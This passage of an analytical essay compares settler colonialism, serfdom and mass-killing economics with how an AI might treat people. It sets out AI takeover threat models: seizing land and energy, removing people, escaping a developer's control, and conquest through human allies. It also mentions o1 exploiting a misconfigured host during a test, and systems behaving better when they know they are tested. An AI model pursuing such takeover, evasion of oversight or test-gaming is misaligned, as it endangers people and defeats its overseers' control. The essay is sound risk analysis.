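The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, were closely related to the Māori but did not fight their invaders. About 900 Māori with guns landed in 1835, when some 1,700 Moriori lived there. The Moriori met in council and decided to keep their old law against killing. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862, after years of slavery and disease, only 101 were left. Nobody knows whether fighting would have saved more of them. Zabel's main conclusion is that even with centuries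 of hindsight it is often unclear what the weaker side should have done, and both the Moriori and the Māori cases support it.

### Whether disease won the Americas

People who study AI have also argued about how much disease explains. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cited Cortés and Pizarro as evidence that a small group with a modest advantage can take over a much larger society. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that disease was the main cause of their success. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir around 1526, and two other sons then fought a civil war that was still going on when Pizarro arrived. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Incas.

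Kokotajlo answered that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized ports around the Indian Ocean without help from an epidemic. In Mexico, Cortés had captured the emperor and allied with the Tlaxcalans before smallpox arrived. Even if disease had killed nine in ten of the native people, the survivors would have outnumbered the Spaniards by about 1,000 to one, rather than 10,000 to one.

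Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed most about how much power a state loses when an epidemic kills 90% of its people. Kokotajlo assumed that it loses roughly 90% of its power. Barnett thought that the epidemic also wrecks the chain of command, so that hardly any power is left. Kokotajlo proposed testing this against the Black Death. If Barnett was right, small bands of outsiders should have taken over parts of Europe afterward. Kokotajlo predicted that few had, but he added disorder and disease to his list of causes and said the exchange had made him less confident.

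Their argument was about conquest, not survival. Even if Cortés could have won without smallpox, disease would still have killed a large part of the population afterward. Barnett thought the lesson for AI was to worry more about pandemics an AI might create on purpose. If he is right, lack of immunity could matter again, this time because an AI deliberately exploited it.

### Evidence that could separate motive from disease

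The best evidence would come from people who caught the new diseases but kept their land and did not have to work for the newcomers. Fiji and Hawaii come fairly close. In Fiji, measles killed about a quarter of the population in 1875. The number of Fijians kept falling until about 1921, when it was some 45% lower than before the epidemic, although they had kept most of their land and few worked on plantations. In Hawaii, the native population fell 87%, from perhaps 300,000 in 1778 to about 40,000 in 1890, while native monarchs still ruled. American planters acquired a great deal of land there, but most of the decline had already happened by the early 1850s.

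New Zealand's fall of 58% lies between these two, so disease could account for all of it. Australia's 97% is higher than both, so killing and the loss of land could account for more of it. The comparison is rough because the starting figure for Hawaii is uncertain and because Fiji, like New Zealand, escaped smallpox.

The order of events can also help separate disease from other causes. Smallpox reached Hispaniola at the end of 1518, but by Livi Bacci's estimate, the island had already lost about nine-tenths of its people by 1514. Other diseases may have arrived earlier, but surviving records describe no epidemic among the Taíno large enough to explain the loss. Forced labor, hunger and the breakup of families, which all followed from what the Spanish wanted, probably caused much of it.

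Historians can also compare people who faced the same diseases under different treatment. In the Jesuit missions of Paraguay, the Guaraní had farmland and regular food, and the priests kept Spanish employers away from most of them. Smallpox struck repeatedly, yet the missions' population grew from roughly 40,000 in the mid-seventeenth century to about 140,000 in 1732, partly because new people joined. Epidemics, famine and unrest then cut it nearly in half within eight years. Between epidemics, the missions gave survivors enough food and security to raise large families. Native people in the mines and on the Australian frontier rarely had that chance. The newcomers' aims may therefore have affected whether a population recovered more than how many people died when a disease first arrived.

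## When taking land pays more than using labor

The Jesuits sheltered the Guaraní for religious reasons, but most colonizers wanted an income. That motive could lead them to preserve native people or drive them out, depending on what the land would earn without them. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers and a ruler who cares only about money.

### What a selfish ruler would compare

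Take one native person and one year. Let *Y* be what the person produces, *S* what it costs to keep the person alive, and *C* the cost of control, such as soldiers, overseers and tax collectors. Removing people also costs money, and a ruler who leaves them in place saves it. Call the yearly saving *R*. At 5% interest, avoiding a removal that would cost 60 per person is worth 3 a year. Finally, let *L* be what that person's land would earn in its next-best use, after all the costs of that use, including other workers. The ruler keeps the person in place when

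*Y* − *S* − *C* + *R* > *L*.

| Per native, per year | Dense farming district | Grazing frontier | Sugar island, a slave costs 50 | Sugar island, a slave costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (*Y*) | 10 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Subsistence (*S*) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Control (*C*) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Removal avoided (*R*) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Value of keeping the person** | **6** | **0** | **17** | **17** |
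| **Value of the land without them (*L*)** | **1** | **20** | **15** | **18** |
| Ruler's choice | keep | remove | keep | replace |

In the farming district, each person lives off one hectare, which would earn 1 as pasture. On the frontier, each person hunts and gathers over 1,000 hectares, which would earn only 0.02 per hectare as sheep pasture, but 20 in total. Clearing the frontier therefore gives the ruler 20 times as much pasture income for each person removed.

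Armed resistance protects people in this calculation by making removal more expensive. On the frontier, though, the one-time cost of removing each person would have to rise from 20 to more than 420 before the ruler left them alone. Poor land protects them better. If the frontier were too dry for sheep, *L* would be close to zero, and a ruler who didn't try to govern the people there would have no reason to pay to remove them.

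The table gives averages, and a ruler may want a few people from a group he would otherwise remove. A 50,000-hectare sheep station would displace 50 people and might need five shepherds. The trekboers at the Cape did much the same when they destroyed San bands and kept some captives as herders.

### When workers are cheap to replace

On the sugar island, native workers produce the same amount in the last two columns, and only the price of enslaved workers from overseas differs. An enslaved worker also produces 30 and needs 6 to live, but costs only 4 to control because he has nowhere nearby to run to. If enslaved workers survive ten years on average, a price of 50 adds 5 a year to the cost of each, and a price of 20 adds 2. The planter replaces the native workers once the price falls below 30.

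Replaceability is how cheaply a ruler can get the same work from someone or something else. Demand for labor protects even highly productive workers only while replacing them costs more than keeping them alive.

The imported workers are in the same position. Suppose that with adequate food and rest, each one earns the planter 20 a year after upkeep and lives ten years, while with less food and rest, each earns 26 and lives five. Harsh treatment brings in 6 more a year, but the planter must spend a fifth of a slave's price on replacement each year instead of a tenth. Working people to death is therefore more profitable whenever a slave costs less than 60. This option also makes native workers less secure, because the planter would now replace them once the price fell below 45. From this reasoning, we would expect the contrast between the Caribbean sugar colonies and the United States after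 it banned slave imports.

A ruler can also need a population without needing every person in it. Suppose 1,000 people in the farming district produce 10,000, and 900 would produce 9,600 because the survivors would take over the empty plots. After paying 7 per person for subsistence and control, the ruler keeps 3,000 with 1,000 people and 3,300 with 900. He would lose a great deal by removing everyone, but he has no financial reason to save a hundred of them from a famine. This may partly explain why British rule in India left most peasants on the land yet did so little for them when crops failed. It can't be the whole explanation, because a bad famine also cost the government revenue.

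### Free land and forced labor

Scarce workers have often ended up as serfs or slaves, even though being expensive to replace might seem to put them in a strong position. Evsey Domar, an economist at MIT, explained why in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), published in a journal the next year as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. He started from the puzzle of why Russian peasants, who were free in 1550, were serfs a hundred years later.

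From the mid-fifteenth century the Moscow government fought long wars and could not pay for its army out of taxes. It gave its soldiers estates instead and expected them to live off the peasants' work. But after 1552 Russia conquered the Volga valley, and peasants left the center of the country for the better land there. Landowners competed for those who remained, and the soldiers lost peasants to richer landowners. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

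Domar argues that nobody with free land available will work for less than he could earn on his own farm, and an employer who pays that much has nothing left for himself. A country can therefore have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. The northern American colonies had free land and free farmers. Russia had free land and landowners who didn't work, and it kept both by making the peasants unfree. Russians continued to measure a landowner's standing by the number of "souls" he owned, often without mentioning his acres.

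Domar also showed why an owner might keep slaves after free workers had become more productive. Suppose a free worker produces 15 and earns a wage of 12, while a slave produces 10 and costs 5 to maintain. The country would gain 5 from emancipation, but the owner's profit would fall from 5 to 3. In a poor, crowded country, by contrast, Domar wrote that workers become free "provided they stay poor", because wages sink to subsistence and owning people becomes pointless.

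Domar acknowledged that free land leads to serfdom only if the government is willing and able to impose it, and he could not predict when that would happen. Western Europe was an obvious problem for the theory, because the Black Death made labor scarce there too, but serfdom did not return. As VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* recounts, the historian Michael Postan and the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued that scarcity weakened serfdom, because peasants could leave for vacant farms. Domar guessed that English landlords had failed to unite, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landlords' peasants to be free to move.

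Later evidence supports Domar's theory somewhat better. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* uses data from 1757 on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia. Where there was more land per worker, lords forced people to work more, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Because all the villages belonged to one serf society, differences between governments can't explain the result. The theory fits colonial Paraguay less well. *Factor Proportions, Public Finances, and Property Rights on Labor Resources* finds that officials, private employers and population changes played different parts in the rise and fall of forced labor there than Domar predicted.

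The Australian frontier also had plenty of land and few workers, yet settlers mostly drove native people off instead of making serfs of them, in large part because they raised sheep. Domar noted that sheep farming uses a lot of land and little labor, and he wondered whether it had helped to free England's serfs by creating a surplus of workers. He dropped the idea for the century after the Black Death, because English wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400. By the sixteenth century, however, English landlords were clearly expanding their flocks at the expense of crops and the people who grew them. Labor shortages lead to serfdom where the best use of the land needs many workers, as grain did in Russia, but on land best used for pasture, the people already living there may be only an obstacle.

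### A model of mass killing

Domar's landowners wanted to keep their peasants, and his theory does not cover rulers who would rather be rid of people. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) asked when a group that cared only about its income would gain from killing large numbers of civilians. They predict that such killing is most likely where resource rents (income from land or minerals beyond the cost of working them) are large, labor is unproductive, society is polarized between groups, and something limits how unequally the winners can share the rents.

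In a working paper with the same title, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) set out a simpler version of the model that makes the reasoning easy to follow. Two groups live in one country, and one of them controls the government. The government's revenue comes from taxing what people produce and from natural resources such as oil. Events happen in this order:

1. The group out of power decides whether to rebel.
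2. If it does, both groups choose how hard to fight. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.
3. The winners give the losers the smallest share of revenue they can get away with, and decide how many of them to kill or expel.

If nobody rebels, the group in power goes straight to the third step, so staying peaceful does not protect the weaker group.

The smallest share the losers must receive depends on their numbers. Let *f* stand for fairness. If *f* is 1, the losers get as much per head as the winners, and if it is 0 they get nothing. A larger *f* might reflect democratic values, foreign pressure or fear of another revolt. Killing some of the losers reduces the share that the rest can claim, but it also destroys the taxes that the dead would have paid. For a country of *N* people, of whom *W* belong to the winning group, the winners' gain from killing *M* people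 is

*f* × *E* × *M* × *W* / (*N* × (*N* − *M*)) − (1 − *f*) × *T* × *M*,

where *E* is the resource rent and *T* the tax each person pays. The first part is the extra rent the winners collect, and the second is the tax they lose.

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 6 million belong to the winning group. Each person pays $200 a year in tax, and the threat of foreign intervention stops the winners from killing more than a million people.

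| Fairness (*f*) | Resource rents | Winners' yearly gain from killing a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | −$40 million |
| 0.8 | $500 million | −$13 million |
| 0.8 | $2 billion | +$67 million |
| 0.2 | $2 billion | −$133 million |

Without resource rents, killing always loses money, because the only thing to share is what people produce. Higher productivity and better tax collection by the government also discourage killing, since each death then costs the winners more.

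In the model, winners kill either nobody or as many people as they can. Each death increases the value of the next to them, because the rents are divided among fewer people. With rents of $800 million and *f* at 0.8, killing 100,000 people would cost the winners about $120,000 a year, but killing a million would earn them about $2.7 million.

The prospect of a massacre also affects how hard groups fight beforehand. If only the larger group would kill after winning, the smaller group has more to lose and fights harder. If both would kill, both fight harder than if neither would.

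### Why fairer sharing can be dangerous

The last two rows of the table assume the same oil and the same people, but killing makes money when the winners must share fairly and loses money when they can keep nearly everything. A government that can take a minority's share of the oil money without killing anyone has less reason to kill. Esteban and colleagues conclude that foreign pressure to treat a minority better can lead a ruthless government to replace discrimination with murder.

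Their example is Darfur, in western Sudan. In the early 2000s Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections. Labor was still unproductive, and foreign governments seemed unlikely to intervene. From 2003, Arab militias with government support killed between 70,000 and 400,000 people in Darfur and displaced about 1.8 million. The case fits the model, but Darfur also had a rebellion, and governments have often massacred civilians to defeat rebels without considering future shares of oil revenue.

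In the model, a threat to intervene against killing works much better than pressure to share. If the winners in the example could kill only a few thousand people before foreign troops arrived, they would gain much less, and where rents are modest they would do better to kill nobody. Esteban and colleagues therefore prefer protecting lives directly to demanding fair shares, though the model does not imply that outsiders should tolerate discrimination.

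The helots of ancient Sparta were too useful to exterminate, but they were not safe. They greatly outnumbered Sparta's citizens, who did no farm work and lived off the land the helots farmed. According to Plutarch, Spartan magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that citizens could kill them without religious guilt. Thucydides writes that the Spartans once invited the helots to name those who had served best in war, pretending that they would be freed. The Spartans chose about 2,000, who put on garlands and went round the temples, and then secretly killed them. They expected the men who thought they most deserved freedom to be the first to revolt.

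Sparta kept the helots as a people because it relied on their labor, and it feared them because they might claim better treatment. But the Spartans picked out likely leaders to kill, whereas the winners in the 2010 model would kill as many as they could. Sparta's selective killing is closer to reducing the cost of control in the earlier condition. A ruler who depends on a people's work may still kill those who make the rest harder to govern.

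### Testing the model on countries and ethnic groups

The 2010 paper tested the model on countries from 1960 to 2007, using a list of mass killings compiled by the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers. The main tests cover roughly 2,600 to 3,200 country-years. They control for income, democracy, ethnic polarization, trade, population, civil war, whether a military officer led the government, and usually whether mass killing was under way the year before.

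Countries that produced more oil relative to the size of their economies were more likely to suffer mass killings. In the main test, the coefficient on oil production was 15.05 with a standard error of 4.15, and it was more than three standard errors above zero in every version of the test that included it. Oil reserves gave a similar result. The practical size of the effect is hard to work out from the coefficients because they depend on how the authors measured oil and national income. The published version of the paper reports that gas and diamonds matter too.

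Other predictions did less well. Income per person, the nearest measure of labor productivity in these tests, usually made no clear difference with controls included. Nor did a recent move toward democracy, which the authors use to represent pressure for fairer sharing, although it did predict more refugees. Each extra point on a 21-point democracy scale was associated with about 260 to 480 more refugees, though the lower estimate is only weakly significant. Oil did not predict refugees, even though the model treats expelling people and killing them as equivalent.

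The authors then asked which ethnic minorities were the targets. They combined maps of oil and gas fields with maps of where groups lived, and analyzed 657 yearly observations of minorities from 1996 to 2000. They controlled for each group's size, language, race, religion and political grievances, and for its country's income, growth, population, terrain and level of democracy.

Groups with oil or gas under their land were more likely to suffer massacres and to be forced to resettle. For massacres, the coefficient was 0.02 for each percentage point of territory, so a group with oil or gas beneath half its land had about 2.7 times the odds of a group with none. The paper rounds that coefficient, so the multiple could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.5.

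Each additional point on an index of economic disadvantage also nearly doubled the odds of a massacre, but made no clear difference to forced resettlement. The paper interprets the index as a measure of low productivity, which would support the idea that useful workers are safer. But a group can be poor because the government discriminates against it, and such a government may also be more willing to kill.

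In these data, larger minorities were at more risk than smaller ones. The same authors found the opposite in a 2014 draft, so a group's size is a poor predictor of its risk.

### How far the economics carries

All of this evidence comes from after 1945, when the great colonial conquests were over, and most of it concerns struggles for control of an existing state. Between 1960 and 2000, by the authors' count, mass killings accompanied 50 of 152 civil wars and none of 23 wars between countries. They argue that two countries have no common budget, so killing the other side's civilians does not increase anyone's share. Their later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (2016), likewise applies the theory to the previous fifty years and to killings by groups in power.

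A settler frontier fits neither kind of war very well, because it usually began as a conflict between separate societies and ended with both under one government. Native people had almost no enforceable claim to a share of colonial revenue, which puts *f* near zero in the model. The model therefore predicts that settlers would exploit them and have no reason to kill them.

Esteban and colleagues saw the difficulty and suggested changing the model for the case of Native Americans. Native people kept settlers from using land and minerals just by living on them, so the rents available to settlers rose as the native population fell. This change makes the model much like the keep-or-remove condition, with physical possession of the land replacing a legal share. They add that the mass killings stopped only when Native Americans accepted, or had to accept, life on reservations. This oversimplifies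 the history, since American soldiers killed at least 150 Lakota in 1890 at Wounded Knee, which was on a reservation.

Another doubt is that armies may have massacred minorities in oil regions to win a war rather than to reduce the number of claimants. The massacre data record soldiers killing people they suspected of supporting rebels, and minorities in oil regions may rebel more often, because they want the oil money for themselves or because drilling has damaged their land. The tests control for a group's demands for autonomy but not for whether it was fighting.

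The model doesn't include hatred, though there is evidence of it in the data. In the same test, having a different religion from the dominant group raised the odds of a massacre more than having oil under the whole of a group's territory. The authors suggest they could extend the model to the Holocaust by including the property the Nazis stole from Jews. But theft can't explain why the Nazis went on killing people who had nothing left to steal, including skilled workers, when German war industry was desperate for labor.

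The model also assumes that killers lose nothing except production. Real governments have to pay and command the people who do the killing, and some of those people refuse. Voters, churches or the metropole may also object. Any of these would make mass killing rarer than the model predicts. Both the model and the keep-or-remove condition treat each side as a single decision-maker with one budget, which does not describe the German settlers and General von Trotha in South West Africa.

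## The case that a resource-seeking AI resembles a settler

An AI that ran its own affairs could face the same choice between keeping people and taking what they live on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, compared AI to settlers in *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024). He wrote that Europeans did not necessarily profit more from Native Americans' labor than from taking their land. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might likewise get more from the energy and matter that people use than from anything people could make with them.

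The argument requires an AI that seeks more resources than it has, can take them, has cheaper workers than people, and doesn't value people for their own sake, but the AI doesn't have to hate anyone.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

A common reply is that people could trade with such an AI because of comparative advantage, the theorem that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the theorem with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

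| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so both gain from trade at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. At a price of two buns, Freedonia bakes 60 buns in 16 hours, makes 15 hot dogs in 9, and trades 30 of the buns for 15 more hot dogs. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Compared with making the same food without trade, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

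Those savings are relative to not trading at all. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's fields and save more than one hour after subtracting the time spent on the war, a selfish Freedonia would do better to seize them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that the theorem assumes both parties own themselves and can refuse to trade. Someone who refuses a conqueror's terms may die instead of returning to self-sufficiency. The same post adds that a conqueror may be able to take both land and labor, and the settlers in Kenya did.

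An example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* can be used to compare trading with taking. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the AI spends 10 joules instead of 20 to get the video, saving 10. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it would gain 1,000 times as much, enough to make 500 videos. As the AI becomes more efficient, it saves less by trading and can make more with any energy it seizes.

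An AI that respected property might still leave people without enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that the theorem of comparative advantage is about who should do which task to maximize output, and doesn't determine wages. About a billion people in Africa already can't afford a healthy diet. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* cites a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If a dollar of computing could do a day of someone's work, an employer would have no reason to pay that person more than a dollar a day.

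### The horses

Yudkowsky's other example is the horse, which comparative advantage did not protect once engines arrived. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why with invented numbers. In a day, a horse can plow one acre or haul one ton for five miles (5 ton-miles), and a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time it takes to plow an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. If a farm has three acres to plow each day and the horse plows one, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. At 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds a dollar a day, so a farmer who spends $1.20 a day on its feed and care is better off without it.

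*Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark making the same point about England, which had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

Feeding horses also took land. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that a grown farm horse ate the output of about three acres of cropland a year. Horses and mules in the United States used 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Over roughly the same period, their numbers on farms fell from 26.7 million to about 3 million, a collapse by the 80% threshold used for native populations. Farmers switched the land to producing food for people. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at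 the Hoover Institution, thinks this is the part that applies to AI. People were fond of horses, and still are, but didn't value them enough to keep giving up that much land.

Most of the horses were not sent to slaughter, though. In 1940 only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and the share was below half even at its later peak. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and much of the decline probably came from breeding fewer new ones. Owners could decide whether their horses bred, but an AI could decide whether people had children only if it already governed them.

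Horses had also benefited from earlier inventions that people expected to replace them. When the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one within three years. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because horses were needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the trains. Human workers have so far gained from new machines in much the same way, but this is only weak evidence that they would gain from a machine that could do all of their work.

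*What About the Horses*, a 2025 essay, argues that people will avoid the fate of horses, which engines replaced. It claims that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, whereas an AI might be worth 1,000 human programmers but only two human economists. People could therefore specialize where the AI's lead was smallest. Unlike horses, people can also use new tools. And because people own the AIs, they would spend much of the new income on things other people make.

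The argument about specialization is strongest when AIs are scarce. Commenters on the essay replied that raising a new human worker takes 20 years and about $300,000, while starting another AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Anyone who could run an extra copy for less than it costs to support a person would not need the person, even for work that people were relatively good at. The argument from ownership may well hold while people control AI, but an AI takeover would end their ownership.

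### Trade with Native Americans

Late in 2025, Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, released an online tool showing how comparative advantage could leave work for people even if AIs were better at everything. Someone attacked the tool in a post, remarking that colonists had not traded much with Native Americans. A critic answered that the two groups had traded intensively for a very long time, citing the fur and deerskin trades, the use of wampum, or native shell beads, as legal currency in Massachusetts, and the large areas of land that Americans bought from tribes. The post's author replied that trade was still minor compared with theft. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* argues that the original post attacked a view nobody held, since Krier had acknowledged that comparative advantage was not enough to make people flourish.

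The critic was right about the history. In 1994 the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney studied when white Americans fought for land and when they negotiated. They found that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare became the usual way of settling disputes, according to the summary in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade*. Candela and Geloso (2021) describe a similar shift in Canada. By the twentieth century, according to the Independent Institute, the United States had paid some $800 million for native land. That is about 40 cents an acre across the contiguous states, while for much of the nineteenth century the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre.

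The price was low partly because, as Wood (1992) concluded in *The elasticity of force*, the government used its military strength to pay less for Indian land. Counting battles also misses a lot of dispossession, because the United States carried out the removals of the 1830s largely through treaties. A small Cherokee faction signed the treaty that gave up the Cherokee homeland, without authorization from the Cherokee government.

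Trade also helped the government get land. In an 1803 letter, Thomas Jefferson wrote that he hoped influential Indians would run up debts at government trading posts and then sell land to pay them off. Native people in New England had been useful to the colonists too, but Massachusetts stopped accepting wampum as legal tender in 1661, and the colonists broke native power in the south of the region in a war 15 years later.

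The American Conservative describes a model by Anderson and McChesney in which disputes turn violent more often when one side has less to lose by fighting. Before the 1840s, settlers mostly had to fight for land themselves, with whatever help a local militia could give. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that after the Mexican War left the country with a standing army, battles outnumbered treaties for three decades. Like settlers backed by that army, an AI with robots to fight for it would not have to risk its own life.

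The critic also argued more broadly that trade usually fails because two parties can't make agreements, and seldom because one is much stronger. People would supply mosquitoes with stored blood if mosquitoes could promise to stop biting. This is a good reason to doubt that power alone rules out trade. But the ability to make agreements did not protect Native Americans from dispossession, though the United States ratified some 370 treaties with them. Years of profitable trade with an AI would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do once it had other workers and cheap weapons.

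### What stands for land, labor and the metropole

| In a settler colony | For an AI seeking resources |
|---|---|
| Land for farms and pasture | electricity, minerals, water for cooling, sites for factories and data centers |
| Settler families and imported workers | copies of the AI, and robots |
| Native workers | human workers |
| Soldiers and militias | robots, cyberattacks, engineered diseases |
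| The metropole | the company that built the AI and the government over it, until a takeover |

An AI's copies and robots would fit the role of imported labor even better than enslaved Africans or indentured Indians did. A planter had to buy or recruit each worker and wait months for a ship to bring them. An AI could start copies of itself in minutes wherever it had chips, though it would have to build robots in factories.

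The comparison fits the metropole least well. London and Berlin sometimes restrained their people in the colonies, as when Berlin canceled von Trotha's order, though too late for most of the Herero. A developer or a government could likewise restrain an AI as long as it could retrain the AI or switch it off. An AI that had taken over would be more like American settlers after independence. Britain had forbidden them in 1763 to settle beyond the Appalachians, but from 1783 it could no longer try to stop them. Unlike London and Berlin, which were an ocean away from the frontier, the developer and its government would be among the people whose land and power the AI wanted.

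### When people produce nothing the AI wants

The table below applies the keep-or-remove condition to people whose output is falling. As in the invented farming district, food costs 6 a year per person, control costs 1, and avoiding removal saves 3.

| Output per person | Value of keeping the person | Land would earn 20 | Land would earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | keep | keep |
| 15 | 11 | remove | keep |
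| 6 | 2 | remove | keep |
| 0 | −4 | remove | remove |

Output here includes food, so people who produce 6 can feed themselves but make nothing else. People who produce zero depend on the AI for food and give it nothing in return. In the third row, only the cost of removal protects them, and better technology would probably lower that cost. If removal were free, the AI would remove people even from land that would earn it 1.

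*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to keep a provisional advantage in physical work and in work whose results are hard to measure. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) considers when people could be displaced from work as horses were, and finds the employment data mixed so far. The lower rows therefore describe a possible future, not the present, when AI still depends on human work.

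The progress that reduces the value of human labor would also raise what an AI could earn from the land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, far less than the 1,000 hectares per person on the grazing frontier described earlier. If land is used for ordinary farming, the world today looks more like the densely populated district that a ruler preserves. But a solar farm covering 0.2 hectares would supply roughly 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool about ten of the most powerful AI chips. If the AI had panels and chips to spare, it would gain from leaving that land to a person only if the person were worth more to it than ten chips running continuously.

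### Where the comparison breaks down

Settlers wanted the places where native people lived, because both needed fresh water, mild weather and fertile soil. An AI needs none of these except perhaps water for cooling. Solar farms covering the Sahara, where few people live, would produce about 25 times as much electricity as the world now uses. An AI with modest needs might leave populated land alone, much as the British left Fijians most of theirs. But if its electricity use started at today's world total and doubled every year, it would exceed what the Sahara could supply in under five years. An AI also does not breathe or eat, so it has no reason of its own to keep the air and climate fit for people. Australian settlers did enormous harm to the native people, but they never wanted to make the country unlivable for humans.

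An AI might also get most of its resources from space, where there is far more energy and material than on Earth. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no interest in people would still want the sunlight that reaches Earth, even though it is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The AI would also have to build its first rockets and factories from what is on Earth, so people could be in the way long before it had the rest of the solar system.

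Yudkowsky argues that companies would not settle for an AI that wanted very little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more persistent, and he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer.

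That is good evidence of persistence, but o1's task had an end. Yudkowsky also mentions the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn but has no use for anything outside the game. He needs further arguments to get from persistence to an unlimited appetite for resources. One is that an AI with a hundred different goals would keep seeking energy if just one of them could always be served a little better with more. Another is that a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. These arguments are plausible, but they are about how minds would work in general, and o1's behavior doesn't test them. The colonial record does support his related point that one ambitious member of a group can be enough. Plenty of colonists at the Cape stayed in town or on the farms they had, but the trekboers who wanted more grazing still destroyed the San.

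Finally, developers train AI systems on a vast amount of human writing and then train them to be helpful and avoid harm. Some people who work with these systems see real signs of empathy in them and expect more capable ones to keep it. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can reliably make a superintelligence care about people. Learning from humans is not much of a safeguard by itself, since the settlers who killed native people in Tasmania and California had grown up among humans and learned that murder was wrong. But the palawa had no say in which settlers came or how their parents had raised them, whereas developers can test a system before releasing it and retrain it if they dislike what they find. The developers' methods are still imperfect, though, and a capable system may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

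## The case that an AI needing human labor resembles a ruler

An AI that seized power today would have only people to mine the materials for its chips, run the factories that make them, and keep the power stations going. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI testing organization METR guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. An AI that relied on people in this way would have the same reason to keep them alive as the British had to keep Indian taxpayers alive.

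An AI that depends on human labor has a reason to spare the people it needs, but it could still have no use for most people. Suppose it needs 50 million workers, about 0.6% of the world's population. Those workers, such as chip engineers and miners, also need food, doctors and schools for their children, so suppose that each depends on nine other people. That makes 500 million people, or 6% of everyone alive. These numbers are invented, and the real figure could be much higher because the world economy is so interconnected.

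### Ruling through native allies

The conquistadors depended on native people even before they had won. According to Kokotajlo, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage and tried to rule the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. Its people rose up and drove the Spaniards out. Cortés came back in 1521 and took the city with an army that was about 99% native. It had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

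Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor, Atahualpa, and gave orders through him before killing him. The Spaniards then ruled through Manco Inca, who escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about 1,000 Europeans and used local men to help garrison the ports he took.

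Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, concludes that military takeover is mostly diplomacy. A newcomer persuades some people to obey, uses them to defeat others, and gains more followers with each victory. An AI might do this as an adviser, and it would not need a robot army, just as Cortés did not need 100,000 Spaniards. The side that listened to its AI would beat the side that didn't, and by the end the AI would be giving the orders.

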